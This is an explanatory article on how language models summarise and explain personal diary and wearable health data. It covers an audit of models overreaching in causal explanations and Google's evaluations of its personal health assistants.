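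| 7 | Headache again. Skipped the run. | 3 |
| 8 | Headache, but finished the report. | 4 |
| 9 | Leftovers, early night. | 4 |
| 10 | No headache today. Lunch in the sun. | 4 |

Summaries can omit recurring details. The writer had a headache on three of the ten days, which might be worth knowing, but each mention is brief and a two-sentence summary could easily leave them all out. Summarising in stages makes this more likely. If a model summarises days 1 to 5 and days 6 to 10 separately, it may drop the only headache in the first half as a minor detail, and that headache will then be missing when it combines the two summaries. In a diary covering several years, a complaint that appears once a month could be left out of every monthly summary.

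Searching the original text avoids that problem but can pick out the wrong days. A search for "headache" finds days 7, 8 and 10. The total of three is correct, but day 10 was free of headaches and the search missed the headache on day 3. If the user then asked whether headaches followed short nights, the program would check the night before day 10 instead of the night before day 3.

**Vivid entries outweighing ordinary ones.** The row with Tom takes up 38% of the diary's words (27 of 72) but only one of its ten days. The writer's average mood rating is 3.5, but weighting each day by its word count would lower it to 2.7, below the middle of the scale. A language model doesn't calculate mood this way, but the long entry gives it far more to write about than "Laundry. Rang Mum." does. It might reasonably call the row the most important event of the ten days, but it would be wrong to describe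 all ten days as bad, since the writer rated seven of them 4.

**Unmentioned events counted as absent.** In the diary, the writer mentions going for a run on day 1 and skipping one on day 7. A model might report that the writer ran once in ten days. But the writer doesn't mention running in the other eight entries, so the true number could be anything from one to nine. "Skipped the run" suggests that running was a habit, and people often don't write down their habits.

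Sensor data can produce the same mistake. One participant's watch in the GLOSS study recorded zero steps for five days, and the retrieval system reported that the participant wasn't physically active. GLOSS found 32,688 steps in the phone data for the same days, and its output said that the participant may not have worn the watch.

To find out how often something happened, a user can ask the model to label every entry before anything is counted, roughly as ReQAP does. The labels need to include "not mentioned" as well as yes and no. For headaches, this diary would have three days marked yes, one no and six "not mentioned". The user can check the labels against the entries, which is much harder to do with a summary.

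## Explaining an unusual day: an audit of 14,922 explanations

A user can check a count of headaches against the diary, but an explanation of one bad night is much harder to check because the cause often isn't recorded. Zhu and colleagues therefore audited 14,922 explanations of unusual days for epistemic overreach. They tested whether the data a model received could support what it wrote, rather than whether the explanation was true.

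### 829 days in students' lives

The days came from three existing collections of student data:

- **StudentLife** followed 48 Dartmouth College students through one ten-week term in 2013, using their Android phones. StudentLife's *Dataset Details* lists sleep, activity, conversations and phone use, along with the number of class deadlines each student had each day.
- **GLOBEM** covers 497 students at the University of Washington. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, describe how undergraduates wore Fitbits and ran a tracking app for ten weeks in each of four years.
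- **CollegeExperience** covers 215 Dartmouth students. According to *Capturing the College Experience* (2024), the researchers followed two groups of first-year students for four years.

Zhu and colleagues looked for days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was low for that student. They subtracted the student's recent average from the day's value and divided the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the student's days usually vary. A day qualified if the result was −1 or lower. For a student who averages 7.2 hours of sleep with a standard deviation of 1.2, a six-hour night just qualifies, since (6 − 7.2) ÷ 1.2 = −1.

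That cut-off is easy to meet. If a student's days follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one day in six is at least one standard deviation below average, and more than half of those days are less than 1.5 standard deviations below. These figures are inferred from the cut-off, not reported in the paper, but they suggest that ordinary variation was the best available explanation for many of these days.

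The team drew up to 100 days at random for each measure in each dataset. StudentLife had only 29 suitable days of low mood, so the total was 829. For each day, a model received the student's baseline and data for the day itself and the two days before it, at one of three levels of detail:

1. **Core evidence:** activity, sleep and mood, where available.
2. **Interaction evidence:** the core evidence plus signals such as calls, screen use, nearby Bluetooth devices or detected conversations.
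3. **Context:** all of the above plus the student's own classes and deadlines in StudentLife, or location and the university's public calendar in the other two datasets.

Three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) each explained all 829 days at three levels under two different prompts, which produced 14,922 explanations.

### The open and restricted prompts

Both prompts asked the model to explain what may have contributed to the unusual day. The first, called "open" in the paper, is meant to resemble an ordinary request to an assistant, but it also reminded the model to separate observations from interpretations, flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. Someone who types "Why did I sleep so badly on Tuesday?" gives no such reminders, so the same models may overreach more in everyday use than they did here.

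The restricted prompt made the reminders mandatory. The model had to use only the listed evidence and propose no cause that it couldn't trace to the data. It also had to acknowledge important gaps, separate observations from interpretations, and never cite an event from after the unusual day. When the evidence was limited, it had to use hedged language such as "may suggest" or "is consistent with".

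### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Zhu and colleagues built the scoring scheme by reading 100 of the explanations and grouping the faults they found into 16 items in five categories.

| Category | Items | What counts as overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3 | An unsupported cause, a coincidence treated as a cause, or a mechanism nobody could observe in the data |
| Missing context | 3 | Ignoring a gap, treating a gap as normal behaviour, or assuming facts that were not provided |
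| Confidence | 3 | Too much certainty, too little hedging, or a broad conclusion from a few days |
| Time order | 4 | Events in the wrong order or on the wrong day, or a cause that comes after its effect |
| Diagnosis | 3 | An unsupported illness, an unsupported state of mind, or an ordinary dip presented as a serious problem |

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered yes or no to each item. The score is the number of yes answers divided by 16. An invented example is the reply "You slept 5.5 hours because you were anxious about work." If Claude answered yes to the items on unsupported causes, too much certainty and unsupported states of mind, the reply would score 3 ÷ 16, or about 0.19.

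All three marks come from one short sentence, so the score doesn't count separate mistakes. A score of 0.19 means that 3 of the 16 items were marked, not that 19% of the reply is wrong. The four time-order items were almost never marked, so including them lowers the scores. Without them, this reply would score 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

### What the models added to the record

The table gives average scores with the open prompt, then with the restricted one.

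| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

Explanations averaged between two and three marked items with the open prompt, and about one and a half with the restricted one. The paper doesn't report how many explanations had any overreach. An average of 2.4 could mean that nearly every explanation had two or three marked items, or that about a third had seven and the rest had none.

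The category scores set a minimum for the share of explanations that overreach about causes. In StudentLife, Claude marked the three items about causes an average of 39.4% of the time with the open prompt. At least one item must have been marked that often, so at least 39% of those explanations contained some overreach about causes. The same reasoning gives minimums of 29% in GLOBEM and 32% in CollegeExperience, though the true shares in all three could be much higher.

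Causes were the largest category in all three datasets. Confidence came next, with scores from 0.232 to 0.263, followed by diagnosis at 0.167 to 0.220. The models rarely got the order of events wrong. They typically described the unusual day correctly, then added a cause or state of mind that the data didn't establish, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

GLOBEM shows how little such data reveals about a person's state of mind. Xu and colleagues compared hundreds of sensor measures with students' depression scores. The strongest links were with sleep over the past two weeks and phone unlocks at night, but the paper reports only that these correlations were above 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation. Since two weeks of sleep data is such a weak guide to depression, a single short night is close to useless. Algorithms trained to detect depression in one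 group of students also barely worked on another.

Scores for missing context were very low, between 0.017 and 0.035, but every prompt helped the models by including a summary of which data were missing. An ordinary watch export doesn't provide this summary.

The restricted prompt helped GPT-5-nano far more than the other models. GPT-5-nano's scores fell by 59% to 63%, which accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the average improvement. It had the most room to improve because its scores with the open prompt were the highest. Qwen also had plenty of room to improve, but its scores fell by only 6% to 18%. The rules probably help a model only as much as it can follow them. Today's larger models might therefore benefit more, but the audit didn't test any.

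### Why more evidence didn't reliably help

The next table shows whether models guessed less when they had more data. It compares average open-prompt scores with only the core evidence and with all the data, including context.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.175 → 0.159 | 0.211 → 0.223 |
| GLOBEM | 0.123 → 0.016 | 0.177 → 0.144 | 0.193 → 0.215 |
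| CollegeExperience | 0.131 → 0.016 | 0.169 → 0.090 | 0.194 → 0.200 |

Overreach fell on average in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, but mostly because of Llama. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as more conservative, but it is also a very small model and may have repeated the figures without explaining them when the record got longer. The scoring scheme can't distinguish good judgement from an empty answer. GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with the full evidence in all three datasets, and under the restricted prompt as well.

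Extra data gives a model more possible explanations for a short night. Suppose we add ten measures that have nothing to do with sleep or with one another. If each follows a normal distribution, at least one will be more than a standard deviation above or below its average on about 98% of days. A model that looks for something unusual to go with a short night will therefore nearly always find it.

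Deadlines in StudentLife are especially easy to mistake for the cause of a short night. If a student has a deadline on one day in five, at random, then 49% of all three-day windows contain at least one. About half of the student's short nights would therefore have a deadline nearby even if deadlines had no effect on sleep. To find out whether deadlines affect sleep, the model would need to compare many nights near deadlines with many other nights, but it had only three days of data and an average.

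A different kind of test seems to favour more context. In *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data*, Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani (2026) generated 10,341 questions from four datasets, including GLOBEM. Some answers used only the user's directly relevant data, while others also used related measures and general health knowledge. A language model judged the answers and ranked the version with the most context first about 70% of the time. It also ranked that version best for grounding in the data.

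But Lu and colleagues didn't manually check whether the answers were correct, and their three human raters agreed poorly. Their result is compatible with the audit's, because an explanation that connects a short night's sleep with screen time and a deadline can seem more insightful than "the record doesn't show why" without being better supported.

### "May suggest stress"

Adding "may" to a claim makes it sound less certain but adds no evidence. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" can still overreach if nothing in the record concerns stress. They recommended "may suggest" in their own restricted prompt, which also banned causes that the model couldn't trace to the data. A model could follow the wording rule and break the rule about causes in the same sentence.

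The phrase "is consistent with stress" is even weaker, because almost any night is consistent with stress. Some stressed people sleep badly, some sleep late and some sleep as usual. A short night is evidence of stress only if the person has short nights more often when stressed.

Even then, the evidence may be weak. Suppose a student is stressed on 30 days out of 100, and short nights follow 25% of the stressed days and 12% of the others. That makes 7.5 short nights after stressed days and 8.4 after the others, so 47% of short nights follow a stressed day. Some of those would have happened without the stress, since short nights also follow calm days. If stress accounts for the entire difference between 25% and 12%, it caused 3.9 of the 15.9 short nights, or about a quarter. A model that attributed every short night to stress would be wrong about three times out of four, even though stress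 doubles this student's risk of one.

These percentages are invented, and a model can't estimate the real ones from three days of data. Saying that stress "may" have caused a short night would be true whether stress caused a quarter of the short nights or one in a hundred.

Readers may also miss the hedge. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people took even "X is associated with Y" to imply that one caused the other. Adding a reason, as the audited models did, can strengthen that impression. According to *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, a result "seems more realistic" if somebody can explain why it is happening.

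StudentLife would allow a more direct test because it asked students to report their stress during the term. The audit gave the models the students' mood reports but not their stress reports. Researchers could check how often the models' stress explanations matched the students' stress reports on days that had both. Frequent disagreement would show that the models' stress explanations were poor guesses, though agreement wouldn't prove that stress had caused the short night.

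### How far to trust the scores

Everything above depends on Claude's marking. To see whether people could apply the scheme consistently, two of the paper's co-authors independently marked 100 explanations. They agreed on whether an explanation contained any overreach in 75% of cases. Their scores differed by 0.091 on average, about one and a half items, which is more than the average gap between the open and restricted prompts. Averaging over thousands of explanations largely removes random disagreement of this kind, but not a consistent tendency to mark strictly or leniently.

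The co-authors also agreed on 86.3% of individual items, but chance alone would produce high agreement because most items were absent most of the time. Two people who each marked 12% of items at random, close to the average rate in the audit, would agree 79% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often Claude agreed with either co-author. They present the human check as a test of the scheme, not of Claude, and acknowledge that automated marking may be biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why this matters. Let θ be the true rate of overreach on an item, *q*₁ the share of real cases that the judge catches, and *q*₀ the share of clean cases that it correctly passes. On average, the judge will report a rate of

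θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

If 10% of explanations have a problem, a judge that flags 90% of those and passes 95% of the rest will flag 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% of all explanations. Correcting this figure requires the judge's two accuracy rates, *q*₁ (90% here) and *q*₀ (95% here), which come from comparing its judgements with people's.

Comparisons between prompts are safer if the judge makes the same errors under both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge's errors differ between the things compared, a correction that ignores the difference can reverse the result. In the audit, Claude could see which prompt had produced each explanation. It may have been more lenient towards replies from the restricted prompt, or towards replies that sounded cautious.

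Leniency alone probably can't explain GPT-5-nano's improvement, because Claude would have had to miss about three in five of the overreaches it would otherwise have flagged. But leniency could easily explain Qwen's 6% fall on CollegeExperience.

In other respects Claude may have been too strict, because its instructions ruled out outside knowledge and common sense as support for an explanation. Xu and colleagues found that students walked less at weekends, so "it was a Saturday" could reasonably explain a day with few steps, but Claude might have marked it as an unsupported cause.

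The 16 items also don't cover failing to question an impossible number, which happened in one of the paper's own examples. GLOBEM's record for one "poor sleep" day lists 25.67 hours of sleep, about two standard deviations *below* the student's average. A day has only 24 hours, so the figure is probably a processing error or a total for several nights. GPT-5-nano described the value as unusual for the student and suggested possible causes. Claude marked it down for the causes.

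### Why a log rarely identifies a cause

A longer and more complete log would make explanations better, but several problems would remain.

Two things can rise and fall together because they share a common cause. In *Individual-centric N-of-1 trials*, one person recorded mood and drinking several times a day for almost three months, giving more than 260 measurements with no missing values. Few personal logs are as detailed or complete. Even so, company or a day off can affect both drinking and mood, so either could explain a better mood on drinking days. The researchers had to include such influences in an explicit model before they could estimate the effect of abstaining.

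Daily and weekly routines cause the same difficulty. Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling personalized treatment effects from “time-of-the-day” confounding in mobile health studies*, warn that it especially affects conclusions about one person. If someone always takes a fast-acting medicine in the morning and does better on a phone test soon afterwards, the improvement may be due to the time of day. In GLOBEM, students took fewer steps and spent longer in bed at weekends. A model's explanation could be that long nights make them inactive, when both changes come from having no classes.

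**Reversed direction.** Drinking and mood affect each other, as do sleep and exercise. In *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR)*, Daza and Schneider (2022) used 222 days of one author's Fitbit data to estimate the effect of activity on sleep and, separately, the effect of sleep on activity. Knowing which came first helps only a little. If a short night comes before an inactive day, the inactivity can't have caused the short night, but an illness could have caused both.

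People ask about a day because it was bad, and a bad day is usually followed by a better one. If a person's days vary independently around a steady average, the day after one that meets the audit's cut-off will be better 92% of the time, whatever the person does. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a terrible night, follows its advice to give up coffee and sleeps better the next night will probably credit the advice. Choosing only bad days also leaves out the normal days needed to test an explanation. If a late meeting came before the short night but also before twenty normal nights, it is a much less likely cause.

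An analyst can still estimate causal effects from a log. According to *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, the assumptions include that the exposure is consistent over time and that the model of what would otherwise have happened is correct. The analyst can state these assumptions so that other people can challenge them. A personal experiment needs fewer assumptions, because the person decides when the supposed cause is present. The audited models had data on only one bad day, the two days before it and an average, which isn't enough for either approach.

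### When a guess is legitimate

The audit's standard is arguably too strict for models. People look at their logs to get ideas, and a reply that never goes beyond the figures gives them few. *The Importance of Starting With Goals in N-of-1 Studies* treats looking for correlations as a way to form hypotheses, which a self-experiment can then test. The user may also know the cause already, such as a late coffee or noisy neighbours, and only need reminding of it.

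Zhu and colleagues don't want to eliminate interpretation either, but their scoring allows little of it. In one StudentLife example, a student had slept 13.86 hours and barely moved. Under the restricted prompt, Llama replied that it couldn't conclusively determine the reason, then offered some possibilities. Claude marked five of the 16 items, including overstated certainty. Some of the possibilities may have gone too far, but a user might reasonably have taken the reply as a list of ideas.

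A guess is legitimate if the user can tell where it came from and what the record contributes to it. *Claims of causality in health news* recommends a similar rule for journalists, which is to write "may cause" for most correlational evidence and keep stronger wording for most experiments. By that rule, "may" requires at least a correlation, which one short night and no record of stress don't provide.

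The replies below are invented, and each would need the figures in it to be correct.

| Reply | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| "You slept badly because you were stressed." | No. The log has no record of stress or of its effect. |
| "Your short night may suggest stress." | No. It is more cautious, but it still presents the log as evidence of stress. |
| "You slept six hours, which is low for you but happens about once a week. The log doesn't show why." | Yes. It describes the night and allows for ordinary variation. |
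| "Stress, noise and late caffeine can all shorten sleep. Your log covers none of them, so these are general possibilities. Do you remember anything unusual about that evening?" | Yes. It labels the ideas as general knowledge and asks the person who might know. |
| "You had a short night before 6 of 10 deadlines and on 8 of 60 other nights. Deadlines may be one reason, though late caffeine could also explain the pattern." | Yes. The log contains a correlation, and the reply names a rival explanation. |

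The last reply is the most useful, but it needs 70 nights of data and a calculation that the user can repeat. For a single bad night, the third and fourth replies are usually the best a model can offer.

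## How Google tested its personal health assistants

A program can check whether an average is correct, but not whether advice on sleeping better is good, because many different replies would be reasonable. Developers therefore ask people to judge such replies. Google has published evaluations of three of its own systems: PH-LLM, a model trained for sleep and fitness coaching; the Personal Health Agent, a research prototype; and the Fitbit Insights explorer, a trial feature in the Fitbit app. The evaluations measured correctness, expert approval and user preference, but did not report whether anyone slept better or got fitter.

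An assistant that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. For example, a sleep coach may approve of advice based on a wrong average, and a user may prefer one wrong answer to another because it is friendlier.

### Exams and case studies

PH-LLM (Personal Health Large Language Model) is a version of Gemini that Google trained further to interpret daily figures from wearables. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in three ways.

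Google first gave PH-LLM multiple-choice exams. It scored 79% in sleep medicine and 88% in fitness, compared with 76% and 71% for samples of human experts. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* later reused sleep and fitness questions that the PH-LLM team had compiled. The sleep questions came from a bank that doctors use when renewing their certification, and the fitness questions imitated the exam for strength and conditioning specialists.

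These scores measure whether a model's general knowledge is correct. An exam question gives the relevant facts about an imaginary patient and a short list of possible answers. When someone uploads a year of sleep data without either of these, the model has to find the relevant nights, notice gaps such as two weeks when the watch was off, and decide whether the remaining data can answer the question. A model that knows every recommended sleep duration could still analyse the data incorrectly, for example by averaging the wrong column.

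The second test was more like reading a person's log. The team and outside specialists designed 857 case studies based on real-world sleep and fitness data, and experts used detailed marking guides to rate the insights and recommendations. PH-LLM did about as well as human experts on fitness. For sleep, the only claim in the published summary is that it improved on ordinary Gemini, which is a lower standard than matching experts.

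The extra training may not explain the fitness result. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, found that ordinary Gemini Ultra 1.0 was also not statistically different from the experts. A finding of no significant difference does not show that two things are equal, because a real difference can go undetected when the rating scale is coarse or the sample is small.

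In the third test, PH-LLM used wearable data to predict how well people would say they had slept. This is a useful check because the users themselves supplied the correct answers. But a model can correctly predict that someone slept badly without identifying the cause.

Google announced PH-LLM, which specialised in interpretation, together with PHIA, a code-writing agent that specialised in calculation. Google Research's *Advancing personal health and wellness insights with AI* argued that a truly personalised assistant would need both abilities. The Personal Health Agent was an attempt to build such an assistant.

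### From "Am I getting fitter?" to a plan

The Personal Health Agent has three specialist parts, each with its own instructions and tools. One analyses the data, one supplies health knowledge, and one coaches the user by asking about goals and obstacles before giving advice. A separate orchestrator selects the parts needed for each question, combines their output and stores what the user has said. All four ran on Gemini 2 models.

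The data-analysis part writes a plan in words before it writes any code. This matters for a question such as "Am I getting fitter?", because no column in a wearable's records is called fitness. The planner receives a description of the available tables and columns with some summary statistics. It then has to settle several things:

1. **What to measure.** The researchers' example uses average daily steps and resting heart rate.
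2. **Which period to cover**, such as the past three months.
3. **How to prepare the data.** This includes handling missing or misrecorded values, and matching workouts to daily totals by date.
4. **Whether enough data remain** to support a conclusion.
5. **What to calculate**, such as an average for each month.
6. **How to test the result**, so that ordinary variation doesn't pass for a change.

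A second stage turns the plan into Python and runs it, trying again after an error message as PHIA does.

The first decision, which measure to use, can determine the answer. Suppose that over three months someone's resting heart rate falls from 64 to 61 while their daily steps fall from 9,000 to 7,500. They would seem to be getting fitter if the plan used heart rate, but less fit if it used steps. Steps are the weaker measure here because they track activity rather than fitness. A person who swaps long walks for cycling will take fewer steps and may well be fitter.

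Google designed the agent to give at least one suitable answer, not to list every reasonable interpretation. That is sensible for a short conversation, but two runs could use different measures, as GLOSS did for "mobility".

The fourth decision is easy to skip. Suppose this person's resting heart rate varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute. With 28 readings in each month, the difference between the two monthly averages has a standard error of 0.8 beats, so a fall of 3 beats is unlikely to be chance. With only six readings in each month, the standard error is 1.7 beats and the same fall could be chance.

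### How good the plans and the code were

The team wrote a 26-item guide for marking the plans. It covered the time period, data preparation, whether there was enough data, summary statistics, statistical tests, and whether the plan matched what the user wanted. Ten data scientists used the guide to mark 141 plans and agreed on about 80% of individual items. The team then built an automatic marker from Gemini models, checked that its scores closely tracked the data scientists' scores, and used it to compare the agent with ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

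The agent earned 75.6% of the available points and ordinary Gemini earned 53.7%. They differed most on whether the plan checked that there was enough data, where the agent scored 66.5% and ordinary Gemini 5.3%. Their scores for choosing statistical tests did not differ significantly.

That 5.3% contrasts with the exam results, in which a model from the same Gemini 2 family, without the new tools, correctly answered 81.8% of more than 2,000 specialist health questions. The exam score alone would not have revealed the other weakness.

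Part of the improvement may come from telling the agent what the markers wanted, since its design goals and the marking guide have much in common, including the check for missing data. The result is therefore weaker evidence of general skill, but it suggests that instructions to check the data can help users.

To check the code, seven data scientists wrote 173 automatic tests based on 25 highly rated plans. Each test runs the model's program on data where the right behaviour is known, including awkward cases such as a record with very few days. The agent passed 75.5% of the tests at the first attempt and 79.0% after up to five retries, compared with 58.4% for ordinary Gemini at the first attempt. Mistakes in handling the data, which usually make the program useless, fell from 25.4% to 11.0%.

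These tests measure correctness under favourable conditions, because people had chosen good plans and rewritten them as exact specifications before the model saw them. In ordinary use, the code would follow the agent's own plan, including any faults in it. The main results don't include the share of vague questions that the agent answered correctly from start to finish. Multiplying the two scores wouldn't give that share, because the first is based on marking points and the second on tests.

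The data were also more complete and reliable than most people's. They came from WEAR-ME, a study of 1,165 Fitbit and Pixel Watch users who agreed to wear their devices on at least three days out of four. The researchers excluded people with short, unreliable or very incomplete records.

### Eleven tasks and who marked them

The 2025 preprint reported ten evaluation tasks. The final version, which Nature published in October 2026, has eleven, after the team added conversations with live users. Health experts and ordinary users spent 1,350 hours on the evaluation.

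| Task | Who or what marked it | Result against the comparison system | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an analysis | Gemini, checked against experts | 75.6% of points against 53.7% | Expert approval, indirectly |
| Writing the code | 173 automatic tests | 75.5% passed first time against 58.4% | Correctness |
| Health exam questions | Answer key | 83.6% against 81.8% | Correctness |
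| Diagnosis from described symptoms | Gemini, using the diagnosis each person reported | First guess right in 46.1% of cases against 41.4% | Correctness |
| Answers adapted to a person | 17 users | 96.9% trustworthy against 38.7% | User opinion |
| Summaries of health data | 5 doctors | 65% useful or very useful against 30% | Expert approval |
| Coaching conversations | 31 users | Preferred on five of six themes | User preference |
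| The same coaching conversations | 3 health experts | Preferred on all six themes | Expert approval |
| Full system, live conversations | 45 users | First choice of 46.7%, against 28.9% and 24.4% | User preference |
| The same live conversations | 3 health coaches | Ranked best 66.7% of the time, against 20.7% and 12.6% | Expert approval |
| Full system, simulated conversations | 20 users and 5 experts | Much the same pattern as the live tests | Both |

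Correctness improved only slightly on the two health-knowledge tasks, by less than 2 points on the exams and less than 5 on diagnosis. The gaps in human approval were often much larger.

The 17 users rated the new system's answers and ordinary Gemini's as similarly relevant and similarly grounded in the data, but they called 96.9% of the new system's answers trustworthy and only 38.7% of Gemini's. They also preferred the new system's citations in 76.9% of comparisons, which probably explains part of the difference in trust. Good citations are useful, but a reply can cite excellent research on sleep and still misinterpret the user's own sleep data.

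Doctors also assessed whether the health summaries could harm someone, which an answer key can't measure. The summaries combined wearable data, blood tests and questionnaires from 30 people. The doctors judged that 83% carried little or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm, even though they preferred these summaries to ordinary Gemini's by a wide margin.

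### Where users and experts disagreed

Experts consistently saw a bigger improvement than users did. In the coaching conversations, the new coach's average advantage was 10.2% in the experts' ratings and 3.5% in the users'. Experts usually thought it did more to help people find their own way forward, but users were evenly split. The experts may have recognised good technique that users missed. However, all three had also been among the 11 specialists whose interviews gave the team its six coaching themes, so they were judging how well the coach followed principles they had helped to set.

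Some results are less certain than they look because the test had only 31 users. The new coach brought 83.9% of conversations to a natural end, compared with 74.2% for the comparison coach, a difference of only three conversations (26 and 23).

In the test of the full system, 45 people each talked to three assistants without knowing which was which. Two were the Personal Health Agent and a rebuilt version of PHIA working alone. The third had the same three specialist parts as the Personal Health Agent, but each part answered separately and the assistant merged their replies. The Personal Health Agent was the first choice of 21 people, the merged system of 13 and PHIA of 11. If people liked all three equally, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly one time in six.

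The users' detailed ratings give stronger evidence, though mainly about conversation. Users rated the Personal Health Agent significantly higher than PHIA for overall quality, personalised coaching, natural conversation and helping them feel in control. For data analysis, they rated it significantly higher than the merged system, but not significantly higher than PHIA. As far as users could tell, the more elaborate design mostly improved the coaching.

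The three professional coaches who read the same conversations had a much clearer favourite. They gave the Personal Health Agent 72.8% for overall quality, the merged system 64.3% and PHIA 54.4%. Two of the coaches specialised in fitness and one in sleep, so their ratings are good evidence about the coaching but weaker evidence about whether the statistics were right.

Each of the 45 users played a WEAR-ME participant with a similar health profile, after reading that person's background and goals, instead of discussing their own data. This let the team compare all three systems on real records, but users couldn't check the answers against what they knew about their own lives. Amanda Caswell knew at once that she wasn't pregnant, but someone playing her would have known only if the briefing said so. The researchers acknowledge that matching people by health condition can't fully solve this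 problem.

The preferences also don't reflect waiting time. In the simulated conversations, the Personal Health Agent took an average of 205 seconds to reply and PHIA took 36. In the live study, the researchers added random delays to all three systems and told users to ignore speed. Some people might choose the simpler assistant if they had to wait almost three and a half minutes for each reply from the better one.

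None of the tasks lasted long enough to show whether people changed their habits. The team says its results concern conversation quality and success on short tasks, and that measuring any effect on behaviour or health would require longer studies in which people take part as themselves.

### The Fitbit Insights explorer

Google had already given people a simpler assistant, the Fitbit Insights explorer, to use with their own data. It ran from 8 October 2024 to 28 February 2025 for adults in the United States with an Android phone and a Fitbit Premium subscription who chose to join. It answered questions about sleep, activity and heart measurements, often with a chart.

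Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe how Google tested it. Their scheme has five principles, which they shorten to SHARP:

- **Safety:** If the user believed the answer and acted on it, how much harm could follow, and how likely is it?
- **Helpfulness:** Is the answer useful, and can the user act on it?
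- **Accuracy:** Did the system misunderstand the question, get facts wrong or contradict medical consensus?
- **Relevance:** Does the answer deal with every part of the question?
- **Personalisation:** Does it use the person's own data correctly, in a suitable tone?

Fifteen physicians and scientists judged safety and medical accuracy. Eighteen raters without specialist training judged the other principles and some aspects of accuracy, including whether an answer had used someone's data correctly. Many general wellness claims had no official guideline to check them against, so the physicians and scientists concentrated on finding statements that the evidence contradicted.

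The team also tried to provoke unsafe replies with 19,490 prompts. Some were openly malicious, and others looked innocent but could lead to a harmful answer.

After early tests of safety and factual accuracy, Google released the feature in stages. About 15,900 people enrolled, 13,300 used it, and 10,600 of those (80%) kept using it after their first try. The team then learned about problems from 383 survey responses, 30 interviews and 20 people who kept diaries of their use:

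- People asked about Fitbit data that the system couldn't read.
- Some answers were obvious or repeated what the app already displayed.
- Many users didn't know what to ask.
- The system forgot earlier conversations, so its answers stayed generic.

The earlier tests had missed these problems partly because the 385 questions in the first test set were written around what the feature was meant to do. The team could use them to find bad answers to expected questions, but not to learn how often people would ask for something else. The team added real users' questions to the next version of the set.

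Users complained about the assistant's usefulness but not its arithmetic. The arithmetic may still have been wrong, because a slightly wrong average is much harder to notice than a missing data type. Winslow and colleagues don't publish the share of answers that contained factual errors or could have caused harm. The evidence from this release is therefore about satisfaction and continued use among people keen enough to volunteer for an experiment.

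### New features bring new risks

The expanded system, called Ask Coach, could read more kinds of data and write code to answer complex questions. When it couldn't answer, it explained why and suggested something it could do. This is more helpful than a general refusal, because a user who learns that there are only four nights of data knows to ask again later.

The model wrote code based on the table's description and first few rows, so it could miss a change of format in later rows.

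Google also gave Ask Coach a memory, which stores short notes such as "Likes bananas". Ask Coach replaces old notes when newer ones contradict them and deletes notes after a reasonable expiry date. Before answering a question, it looks for relevant notes. In one example, it retrieves the note "Watches TV late at night" for a question about improving sleep, because late-night TV could affect sleep.

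A note like this can supply context that a watch doesn't record. It can also encourage conclusions that the note doesn't support, such as that late television affects this person's sleep.

### Getting raters to agree

Human ratings are only useful if different raters would give similar ones. Winslow and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The median was 0.05 when raters had no written guidelines, barely better than chance, and 0.75 when they had them.

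A second experiment compared ways of training the raters. Median agreement was 0.22 among raters given only guidelines and 0.80 among those given practice questions and immediate feedback. But raters with only guidelines had reached 0.75 in the first experiment, so agreement must depend heavily on other things, such as who the raters are or what they are rating.

Experts can also disagree when they rate a model's advice. In *Assessment of Recommendations Provided to Athletes Regarding Sleep Education*, raters with experience or education in sleep judged advice from GPT-4o and Gemini, and their agreement scores ranged from only 0.183 to 0.296. This may be because no single approach suits every athlete, in which case a different panel of experts could reasonably prefer a different answer.

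Training raters makes their ratings more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. If the worked examples include high scores for a confident explanation of one bad night's sleep, well-trained raters will learn to score such explanations highly too, and they will agree closely with one another.

### From prototypes to the coach

*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* describes a rapid move from prototypes to consumer products between late 2025 and early 2026. This included Google's coach, which Patel and Thng announced as a public preview in October 2025, at first for eligible Fitbit Premium users in the United States with Android phones. The coach's design resembles the Personal Health Agent's, with one agent that runs the conversation, one that analyses data and others with specialist knowledge.

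According to its announcement, Google tested the coach using the SHARP principles, with more than a million human ratings and over 100,000 hours of work. This is far more testing than in the published studies, but these figures measure effort rather than accuracy. The announcement doesn't include an error rate or a comparison with another product.

Google developed all three systems and ran the evaluations itself, which let it choose the questions, the comparison systems and the marking guide. It mostly compared the systems with its own models. The results may still be right, and several are unflattering, including the 5.3% for ordinary Gemini and the 17% of summaries with some potential for harm.

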